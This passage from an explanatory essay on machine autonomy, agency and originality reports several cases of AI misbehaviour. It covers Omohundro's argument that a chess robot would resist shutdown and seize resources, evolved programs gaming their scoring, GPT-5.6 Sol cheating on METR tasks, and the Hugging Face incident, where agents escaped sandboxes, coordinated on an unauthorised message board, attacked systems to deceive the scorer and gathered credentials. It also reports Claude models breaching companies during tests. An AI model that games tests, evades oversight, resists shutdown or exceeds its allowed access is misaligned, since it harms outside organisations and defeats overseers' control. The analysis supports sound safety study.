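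Tay's actions stayed within this limit because its output went to Twitter, which published it as text. A language model also produces only text, and if people only read that text, the model is in much the same position as Tay. But if another program runs the text as commands, the same model can delete files, install software and contact other computers. The two cases differ in what happens to the output, which is part of the function *g* in the section on actuators.

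Many software agents can use a command line or a browser. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible commands of 100 characters, using the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. That is far fewer than the number of ways the Roomba could drive for an hour, but the agent is much harder to predict because no simple fact stays true after every command, the way "the robot is on the floor" stays true wherever the Roomba drives. One command can install a program that makes new commands available. A command's effects also depend on which other computers are connected and what faults their software contains.

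The designers of such an agent have chosen its interface, as Johnson and Verdicchio say, but they have not chosen or even listed the acts the agent could put together with it.

### A chess robot and its plug

Johnson and Verdicchio direct much of their argument at a scenario by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) claimed that unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself. He sets out the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013).

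The robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and this one rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot always takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It can't win games while unplugged, so stopping people from unplugging it raises its expected utility. The function doesn't penalize murder, so Omohundro concludes that the robot will become a killer. More computing power and money for chess books and tutors would also help it win, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

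Suppose the robot will win 100 games this year if it keeps its power, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will unplug it before the first game. If it ignores the plug, its expected number of wins is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If guarding the plug removes the risk but takes up the time of one game, the expected number rises to 99, so a robot that maximises expected wins will guard the plug.

To make this calculation, the robot needs a model of the world that includes the plug, and it needs some way to guard the plug. AlphaGo had neither, because its search tree contained only board positions and it could only make a legal move or resign.

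Johnson and Verdicchio give roughly this reply, calling the idea of machines that conjure up acts out of nothing "nothing short of magic". They say a chess robot could kill only if someone had given it sensors that detect people and actuators that can harm them. The command to pull a trigger would also have to be in its memory, whether a programmer wrote it or the robot acquired it through machine learning.

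The reply holds for an ordinary chess program but is weaker for a robot. A robot that moves real chess pieces already has an arm that can grasp objects, and probably a camera. It wouldn't need a specific command to pull a trigger. The door-opening robots in the section on actuators had commands only for their joints, and training combined these into a movement that nobody had programmed.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro on different grounds. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space people defined for it, so the program can't pursue that goal by strategies outside the game. It anticipates the reply that some algorithms might have a wider search space. A software agent with a command line is a good example of such an algorithm.

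Even a program that only plays a game can win by affecting something outside the game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which copies programs with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. The network's only output was its choice of square, and it won many games by choosing one extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the match.

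The network had no representation of its opponents' memory and didn't need one, because the evolutionary procedure kept whatever won, and an opponent's crash counted as a win. Someone who listed every output the network could give would have included the distant squares, but probably would not have foreseen that playing them would crash opponents.

### Unexpected ways to succeed

Lehman and colleagues' collection contains 32 such anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. In most of them, the researchers wrote a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, and evolution produced candidates that scored well in ways they had not expected.

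Some of these surprises were new ways to reach the intended goal, as move 37 was for AlphaGo. In one study, researchers trying to keep a six-legged robot walking after damage searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but in simulation it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

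In other cases, the result satisfied the fitness function but defeated its purpose.

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A creature that walks | Average speed over the ground in ten seconds | A tall, rigid body that fell over |
| A working sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| A program with the right output | How closely the output matched a stored answer | A program that deleted the stored answers |
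| A program that avoids endless computation | Use of the processor | A program that slept forever |

The falling creature scores by being tall. When a rigid pole of height *h* topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by *h*/2. The centre of a 10-metre pole therefore moves 5 metres in the ten seconds, an average of half a metre per second, and a taller pole scores higher. To prevent this, the programmer had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

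The empty list passes because a list is in order if no number is greater than the one after it, and an empty list has no numbers to compare. A second test to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have prevented this. In the case of the deleted answers, the test gave a perfect score when the answer files were missing. After one program deleted them, the other programs in the population got perfect scores as well.

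One anecdote bears on Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that a machine's body limits what it does. Researchers disabled the command that opened and closed a simulated arm's gripper, expecting the arm only to push a box around the table. The search found a way to strike the box so that it forced the fingers apart and became wedged between them, which let the arm carry it.

The other concerns NERO, a video game in which players trained simulated robots and placed walls in their way. During development, the robots evolved a way to wiggle straight up the walls because of a little-known fault in the physics simulator. A limit that exists only in software depends on that software working correctly, so a Roomba's owner, who can rely on real gravity, has better reason to expect the robot to stay on the floor.

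Whether a surprise counts as a clever solution or a cheat depends on what people wanted. Lehman and colleagues classify one evolved program as a legitimate success because it followed a trail of food and stopped exactly at the end. Its sensors couldn't detect where the trail ended, but it could stop there by counting its steps. A researcher who wanted a program that could follow trails of any length might call the same trick a cheat.

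The collection can't show how common such surprises are, because its editors chose the best of 90 submissions. They say that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often by selecting for something other than what the researchers intended.

### A test score that depends on the cheating

The same problem affects measurements of language models' capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026).

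Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR tested the model. METR gave it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

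By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, it was more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that it was 71 hours when METR left those runs out. Excluding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

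How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it properly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the evaluators discard the four cheating runs, the rate is 50 per cent, because three of the remaining six runs are successes. Depending on the rule, the task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon, well within it or exactly at it.

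The model did the same things under all three rules, so which figure is right depends on what the evaluators want to know rather than on how the model behaved. If they want to hire it out as a programmer, they can reasonably count the cheating as failure, but if they want to know what it might do to get past an obstacle, they should pay close attention to the runs where it cheated.

### The Hugging Face incident

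A month later, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no access to the internet or other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

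OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

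Each task required an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it had exploited the target software. According to OpenAI, most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, so they kept looking for ways to deceive the program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. The agents continued attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, but this did not improve their scores.

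OpenAI says that attempts to find solutions online were a primary cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to find the answers. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test.

Several human decisions made this possible. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It had connected the sandboxes to an internal service with internet access so that agents could install software. It also had not applied its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

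The choice of tasks mattered too. The 898 tasks included 198 (about 22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that many of the agents were given impossible tasks by mistake, because the test's developers could not always tell whether a weakness could be exploited.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by agents took down the internal service. The security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning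 signs and failed to act on them.

Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was investigating itself. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

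### The same commands in a different place

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by another company.

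According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a "configuration error" gave the models access to the open internet. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April. All three mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation.

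In these tests, the task was to break into the target. A command that succeeds in a simulation becomes an intrusion if it reaches a real company's computer. The program *f* can be the same in both cases, and only *g*, the world that receives its output, is different, so no one could have told which would happen by studying the model alone.

Such events can also be hard to find by sampling. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident took place in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of them.

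### Access without foresight

Johnson and Verdicchio complain that stories about dangerous machines leave out the people whose decisions made the danger possible. The 2026 incidents support them on this point, because people connected the sandboxes to other systems, reduced the safeguards and restarted the tests. Every agent command that took effect ran on a computer that somebody had made reachable, deliberately or by mistake.

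But designers can give a machine access without knowing what it will do with it. OpenAI intended its agents to be able to install software but not reach the internet, and it had tested the sandbox. The agents combined faults in the internal service that OpenAI had not known about, so the design allowed more than OpenAI intended. A Roomba's design allows little more than its makers intended, because a software fault cannot give it new hardware.

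The incidents also partly support Omohundro. In 2017, Johnson and Verdicchio wrote that machines like the ones he described were impossible with the computing of the foreseeable future. Nine years later, software agents with the narrow goal of passing a test broke into other organisations' computers, as Omohundro had predicted his chess robot would. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which resembles the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro describes.

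His explanation fits less well. He derived these drives for systems that maximise expected utility, and it is doubtful that a language model does so. Some agents that came across the message board refused to take part because, according to their written reasoning, the activity was unethical. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. This reinforcement is a more specific cause than a drive common to all rational systems. In a later test, models became up to 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, or even less likely than that, when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service.

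Those instructions made an attack less likely but did not make it impossible. Physically removing a connection gives a firmer limit. An agent on a computer with no link to any other machine could not have reached Hugging Face. But someone would have had to install all the software it might need before it started.

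## Whether a machine that surprises its maker has originated anything

Simulated evolution produced a robot that walked on its elbows, and AlphaGo played move 37. Both results surprised the programmers, and philosophers disagree about who deserves credit for such results. The disagreement goes back to Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on a computer that nobody finished building.

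### What Lovelace was describing

Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine was a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards, as the Jacquard loom did for weaving patterns. In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. She said it could carry out any procedure that people knew how to order, but could not anticipate mathematical truths. Its purpose was to help people make available "what we are already acquainted with".

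Although Lovelace said the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, she thought it could produce results that nobody already had. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine worked from starting numbers that somebody first had to calculate. The Analytical Engine needed only the sequence of operations, so it could solve a problem that nobody had ever worked through. One of her examples was a set of about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion. Astronomers' published values agreed exactly for only 101 of them, and for 14 they disagreed even on the sign. She thought the engine would eliminate the errors of calculation.

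Her last note sets out how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each one follows from those before it. In modern notation, starting from the second and leaving out the zeros, the sequence begins

1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30, 5/66, −691/2730

Nothing about the first five fractions suggests that 691 will appear. Someone running the engine for the first time might well have been surprised by it, but the number follows from a rule that mathematicians had known for more than a century.

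Lovelace suggested inventing formulas arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, which would give results "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She expected this to be little more than a philosophical amusement. Rule 30, the cellular automaton with the random-looking column, is a formula of roughly this kind. She also thought that the engine might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between notes in a suitable form. So she accepted that a machine could produce unexpected and complicated results, but in her view it would not have originated them, because people had supplied the procedure.

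### Turing's replies in 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to his view that a machine might one day pass for a person in a typed conversation. He replied first that her lack of evidence for machines that could learn did not show that such machines were impossible. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that could learn.

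Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work didn't come from teaching or from following well-known general principles. He preferred another version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it from experience. Machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated in a hurry. He might assume, for instance, that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, and forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

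Turing's surprise at a machine is a weak reason to give the machine credit, since the surprise came from his own carelessness. He expected critics to attribute it to a creative mental act on his part. He answered that recognising something as surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the surprising thing comes from a person or a book.

Turing's better argument is that someone can know a set of rules without knowing everything that follows from them. Philosophers and mathematicians, he wrote, tend to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, so that merely working them out has no value. The five-state busy beaver machine is a good counterexample, because nobody can tell when it will stop just by reading its table.

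Turing came back to Lovelace at the end of the paper, where he proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through signals for reward and punishment. The teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine, so Turing found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He noted that Lovelace had not written "only". DeepMind's programmers, for example, knew how to order AlphaGo's network to adjust its weights after each game, but not how to order it to beat Lee Sedol.

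Turing thought that a learning machine should probably include a random element, because learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. His example of a search was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 finds the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, whereas random guesses would take about 150 tries on average. Although counting is faster in this example, he argued that random search works better when there are many solutions and a systematic search might have to cross a long stretch without any, and he believed that learning was usually like that.

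Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. If each idea led on average to 0.8 further ideas, one idea from outside would produce about five in total, counting itself. If each led to 1.2, the expected total would have no limit. He asked whether a machine could pass this threshold, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. But it suggests a different account of originality, based on what a mind or machine does with an idea, even if someone else supplied it.

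### Free will, radium and a seed in the ground

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC radio talk, Turing accepted Lovelace's remark as a description of how people used computers at the time. Mathematicians planned the whole calculation in advance and wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen. Turing believed people could use computers in other ways.

Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. Turing saw two ways to reconcile these. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will although nothing in their behaviour reveals it. In the second case, a machine that imitated them perfectly would still be a sham. He did not know how anyone could decide between the two, but in either case the machine would have to appear to have free will.

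Turing said that a machine's designers could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that they didn't need to, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. The year before, he had described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from those it had already given. The program was deterministic, like a pseudo-random generator. Turing did not think that either kind of randomness solved the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

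Turing answered Lovelace more directly in the broadcast than in the paper. He said that, barring a mechanical fault, a machine can certainly do only what we order it to do. But we may not know what our orders will lead to, just as we can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would "be inclined to say that the machine had originated something". He rejected the view that the behaviour was implicit in the program and that all the originality belonged to the programmers.

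The word "interesting" excludes the sixteen-digit replies but not 691, which appears in several parts of number theory and which nobody could have guessed from the earlier fractions. By Turing's standard, the Analytical Engine might therefore have originated something by doing exactly what Lovelace described. The standard also depends on the observer, since a result that surprises one programmer may be routine for another who has done the calculation.

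### Surprise without originality

In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021), the legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argues that Turing answered a question Lovelace hadn't asked. Delacroix points out that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and that surprise and originality overlap only occasionally. A rainbow can surprise someone without having originated anything. An unrecognised artist may do original work that surprises nobody, and a person who follows instructions exactly may surprise many people if somebody designed the instructions to do so.

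Delacroix separates trivial surprises from non-trivial ones. People have trivial surprises all the time, because they can store and process only limited information. Turing's mistake about the voltage is an example. A non-trivial surprise makes people reconsider how they understand themselves or the world. In her view, a surprise is relevant to whether a machine can originate something or think only if it is non-trivial and somebody's effort to be original helped to produce it.

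Delacroix discusses two measures of surprise that make the first distinction more precise. Shannon surprise depends only on how improbable an event is, and equals −log₂ of its probability. Google estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which gives the move a surprise of 13.3 bits. Any particular sequence of twenty bits from an ideal beam splitter has a surprise of 20 bits, so by this measure it is more surprising than move 37. Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes someone's beliefs. The twenty bits would hardly change a physicist's beliefs about the beam splitter, whereas move 37 changed what professionals believed about playing on the fifth line. Bayesian surprise is much closer to what Delacroix means by a non-trivial surprise, although she thinks neither measure can capture surprises that come from somebody's effort to be original.

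She also distinguishes operational autonomy from creative autonomy. A pupil who has mastered long division has operational autonomy in that task, and so does a computer that plays chess. Creative autonomy, an idea she takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden, is the ability to question and change given rules or conventions. Delacroix adds that to originate something, a person must also understand what others expect, in order to challenge those expectations and still make sense to them. She doesn't require creation out of nothing, which people can't do either.

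### Who originated move 37?

By these distinctions, move 37 caused a non-trivial surprise. The rules of Go allowed it, but it conflicted with strategic assumptions that experts shared, and they had to reconsider their understanding of the game. *Can computers surprise us?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021), a short version of Delacroix's argument, explains that most people were instead surprised that a machine could surprise the experts.

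Delacroix nevertheless calls the move "generative" rather than original. AlphaGo needed only operational autonomy to find it. The experts could have dismissed it as one more new move, but they recognised that it challenged their assumptions, so in her view the experts, not AlphaGo, originated something.

One of Delacroix's reasons would also rule out original theorems in mathematics. She says that AlphaGo only made available what people were already acquainted with, because experts know the rules of Go. Mathematicians know their axioms just as well, and every theorem they prove follows from those axioms, yet Delacroix herself gives a friend's original theorem as an example of originality. Turing's point about consequences applies here, since everyone at the match knew the rules without knowing that they made move 37 promising.

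Her argument therefore has to rest on the effort behind the move. Lee's move 78 in game four also kept to the rules and came as a shock. Lee may have understood which assumptions he was challenging, or he may just have been looking for any way to save the game. AlphaGo's policy network gave it a crude model of what people expect, but nothing in its search rewarded a move for being unconventional. AlphaGo didn't originate move 37 if originating something requires an attempt to challenge expectations, but it has a strong claim if finding something valuable that nobody had thought of is enough.

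Delacroix was more hopeful in an earlier draft, *Taking Turing by surprise?* (2018). She observed that people develop their norms from earlier norms, somewhat as a learning program does, and expected that computers might one day surprise us in ways that matter ethically. In 2021 she reversed Turing's question and asked whether people could surprise a computer in a non-trivial way.

### A portrait with several makers

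Even when people agree that a machine didn't originate its output, it may not be clear who did. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, advertised as the creation of an algorithm, for $432,500. McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019), in *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, describe how the French collective Obvious made it with two neural networks, one that generated images and another that was trained to distinguish them from the training images. Obvious relied largely on code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who received no share of the money, and Barrat had built on the work of other researchers.

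McCormack and colleagues consider such a network's autonomy very limited, because it can only produce images within a narrow statistical range derived from its examples. They compare saying that an AI created the picture to saying that a word processor created a letter. The comparison seems too strong, since the writer of a letter chooses its words, while nobody at Obvious chose the position of each brushstroke. McCormack and colleagues do suggest that common sense should recognise a program as at least a partial author when it changes in response to its surroundings and does things its programmers never anticipated.

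### The Lovelace test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Bello and Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test. They object that Turing's imitation game encourages programmers to use tricks. A machine passes their test, roughly speaking, if it produces an output and its designer cannot explain how it did so. The output can't be a hardware fluke, as meghan elizabeth notes in *The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing Test At Detecting AI*.

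Suppose a program composes a tune by choosing sixteen notes with a pseudo-random generator, which it seeds from the clock without recording the seed. The next day its designer can't say why the fifth note was a G. If accounting for an output means explaining why the machine produced that one and not another, the tune passes the test, and so would a printed list of dice rolls. A defender of the test can reply that the designer knows exactly how the program makes tunes and lacks only the seed. If a beam splitter replaced the generator, there would be no seed to find, but the designer could still explain how the device turns photons into notes.

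A trained network is a harder case. AlphaGo's designers had all its weights and could in principle trace every multiplication that led to move 37. If such a trace counts as an explanation, no deterministic program can pass the test, because its designer can always trace what it did. If the designers must instead explain the move in terms of Go strategy, AlphaGo may well pass. But it would then also pass for its blunder after Lee's move 78, and a spam filter would pass whenever it discarded a legitimate email for reasons its builders couldn't work out. The test would then measure how hard a network is to interpret, regardless of the quality of its output.

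Passing could also be temporary. Researchers have extracted some chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. If somebody did the same for move 37, AlphaGo would no longer pass, although neither the program nor the move would have changed. Bach is no less original when a musicologist explains how one of his fugues works.

Marks, in *Machines with Minds?*, defends the distinction behind the test. He admits that programs' answers sometimes surprise him but says they always result from the programming. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) likewise denies that surprising results amount to creativity. But Turing had already granted that a machine only follows its orders, so that fact alone can't settle whether everything original in the result was already in the orders.

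The computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a replacement, Lovelace 2.0, because he thought the original test lacked clear or measurable parameters. According to R&D World, an evaluator defines constraints and doesn't have to judge whether the result is surprising. For example, the evaluator might ask for a story with a certain plot and a talking cat. This version is much easier to administer, but it no longer depends on what the designer knows, so a program could pass by doing exactly what its designer expected.

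### New results in mathematics

Mathematics offers better evidence than art, because people can check whether a result is correct separately from whether it is new. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Strassen's method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, so applying it twice, to 4 × 4 matrices divided into four blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

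Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying out the 48 products. Its novelty is harder to judge, because Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that needs only 46. Waksman's method relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so, unlike Strassen's, it doesn't work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't rely on this, but it was new only among methods that work on blocks.

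That October, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open, which meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that the model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. The solutions were useful to Bloom's site, but mathematicians had originated them, in some cases decades earlier.

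In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported a stronger case, Erdős problem 728, which AI systems had solved more or less autonomously after some feedback on a first attempt. GPT-5.2 and a system called Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can't check whether a proof is new, so people searched the literature. They didn't find the same result, but they found similar ones with similar proofs. The problem's wording was also unclear, so contributors to Bloom's site had to reconstruct what Erdős had probably meant, which is the kind of interpretive work that Delacroix thinks machines can't yet do.

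If the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, its novelty is much easier to establish, because mathematicians had been looking for one since 1859. But a mathematician produced it with Claude's help, and checking the proof doesn't show which of them thought of it.

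## How these senses differ from human autonomy and agency

People who hear that a machine is autonomous may assume that it has free will and interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio trace much of the public fear of AI to this assumption. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what it takes for people to govern themselves, none of which involves random numbers, sensors or motors.

### A law of one's own

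In 1785 Immanuel Kant distinguished things that behave according to laws from beings that act on their idea of a law. Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate this with leaves, which turn towards the sun without any idea of the laws of nature they follow, and a person who chooses to keep a promise, understanding the rule and able to break it. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on, and this must be a law it could want everyone to follow. A man who does whatever he feels like is not autonomous in this sense, because his inclinations govern him.

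Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, restates the idea without most of Kant's metaphysics. He takes "self-law" to mean forming one's own rules by reasoning, though he notes that it could also describe someone ungovernable. On his account, behaviour counts as an action if it can be explained by both physical causes and the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only physical explanations, but when someone holds her breath during hiccups, her behaviour is also explained by her wish to stop them.

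The reasons must also be consistent. Suppose someone lies whenever it is convenient. If everyone with the same reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasoning is incoherent, so the lie is not an action, and that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. But a swindler's plan to cheat a pensioner explains why he picked up the telephone, so it seems better to say that he did act, but wrongly.

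### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt proposed a different account in 1971. He compared two drug addicts who both want the drug. One wishes this desire would not move him to act, while the other is content with it. When the reluctant addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse. Frankfurt called a being that doesn't care which of its desires wins a "wanton".

Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. He added that it matters how people come to accept them. If a hypnotist made the reluctant addict content with his addiction, his new attitude would not make him autonomous.

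A common objection is that a desire about desires is just one more desire with its own origin, so it isn't obvious why it should represent what the person really wants. The same difficulty arises for a language model, whose statements about its own aims come from training. But people's values come partly from their upbringing, so an outside origin alone can't rule out autonomy.

### Acting for a reason

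The standard theory of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), requires less. On this theory, people act intentionally when they do something because they want a result and believe the action will bring it about. For example, a woman fills the kettle because she wants tea and believes she needs hot water.

Davidson held that the desire and belief must cause the behaviour, but he saw that this is not enough. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man hanging from his rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause the man's fall, but the climber does not drop him intentionally. For the act to be intentional, they must cause it in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

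Another objection, which Hooker reviews, is that when we look closely at an action, we find no agent, only events that cause other events. If this is a problem, it affects people as much as machines, so it can't show how they differ.

### Five machines

The table applies the three accounts to machines from earlier sections.

| Machine | Gives itself a law | Endorses its own desires | Acts from intentions |
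|---|---|---|---|
| Random generator | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Only as a figure of speech |
| Roomba | No | No | Only in a very thin sense |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Arguably, within a game |
| Software agent | Can state and follow principles | Can write about its aims | The strongest case of the five |

A thermostat's two switching temperatures describe its behavior, and saying that it wants the room to be at 20 °C and believes it is at 19 adds nothing. AlphaGo, by contrast, compares the likely results of many moves before it plays one. Its estimates work somewhat like beliefs, and its goal of winning works somewhat like a desire.

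AlphaGo could not consider whether winning was worthwhile, or lose on purpose to spare an opponent's feelings. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) make the same point about a Mars rover in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They describe agents as beings that things can be "up to", and it isn't up to the rover whether to explore.

Some software agents built on language models appeared to act on a principle in the Hugging Face incident, when they refused to join in and gave an ethical reason in writing. Researchers could test whether the written reason made a difference by editing an agent's reasoning before it acts and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If it did, that would be good evidence that the agent acts for reasons in Davidson's sense. It is much harder to test whether the agent also endorses those reasons, because training can produce a statement of endorsement as easily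 as any other sentence.

Hooker thinks it is rational to regard a machine as an agent if people can routinely get it to explain its actions by giving reasons. In his example, a household robot is asked why it has not washed the dishes, and it replies that its joints are starting to rust and its mechanic advised it to stay away from water. Language models now give such explanations fluently, which makes the test easier to pass than it was in 2018 but also less informative, since a model may offer a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did, as people sometimes do.

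### A die and a promise

Being unpredictable doesn't make something autonomous. Nobody can predict how a die will land or whether it will rain three weeks from now, but neither the die nor the weather has reasons for what it does. If the random output of a beam splitter controlled someone's arm, her movements would become harder to predict and she would have less autonomy.

Autonomy doesn't require unpredictability either. Suppose a woman has promised to repay a loan on Friday and has always kept her promises. Her friends can predict with near certainty that she will pay, because they know she takes promises seriously. If she became erratic, they might suspect that she was ill or that someone was threatening her.

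Hooker accepts that machines, like people, can be predictable and still be agents. An owner who could use the household robot's program to predict everything it would do could still regard it as an agent, provided its reasons also explained its behaviour. Hooker sees a difficulty only when people receive a prediction about themselves. Someone watching a brain scanner that shows when she is about to move her finger may be unable to choose freely whether to move it, because knowing the prediction interferes with her deliberation.

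Autonomous people sometimes use randomness deliberately. Wheeler's *Autonomy* gives the example of tennis players who spin a racquet to decide who serves first. They give up control of one decision because they want it to be fair. The trading program's random tie-break is similar in form, but the program's designers chose it, so it is evidence of their autonomy rather than the program's.

### The Volkswagen defeat device

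Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, distinguish two meanings of agency. Causal agency is the capacity to bring about effects, which any working artefact has, such as an alarm clock that wakes someone. Intentional agency is the capacity to act from intentions, as a person does when she tells a friend that it is time to leave.

Their main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect when a car was being tested for emissions. During a test, it adjusted the catalytic converters and valves so the car passed. In ordinary driving it turned this equipment off, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

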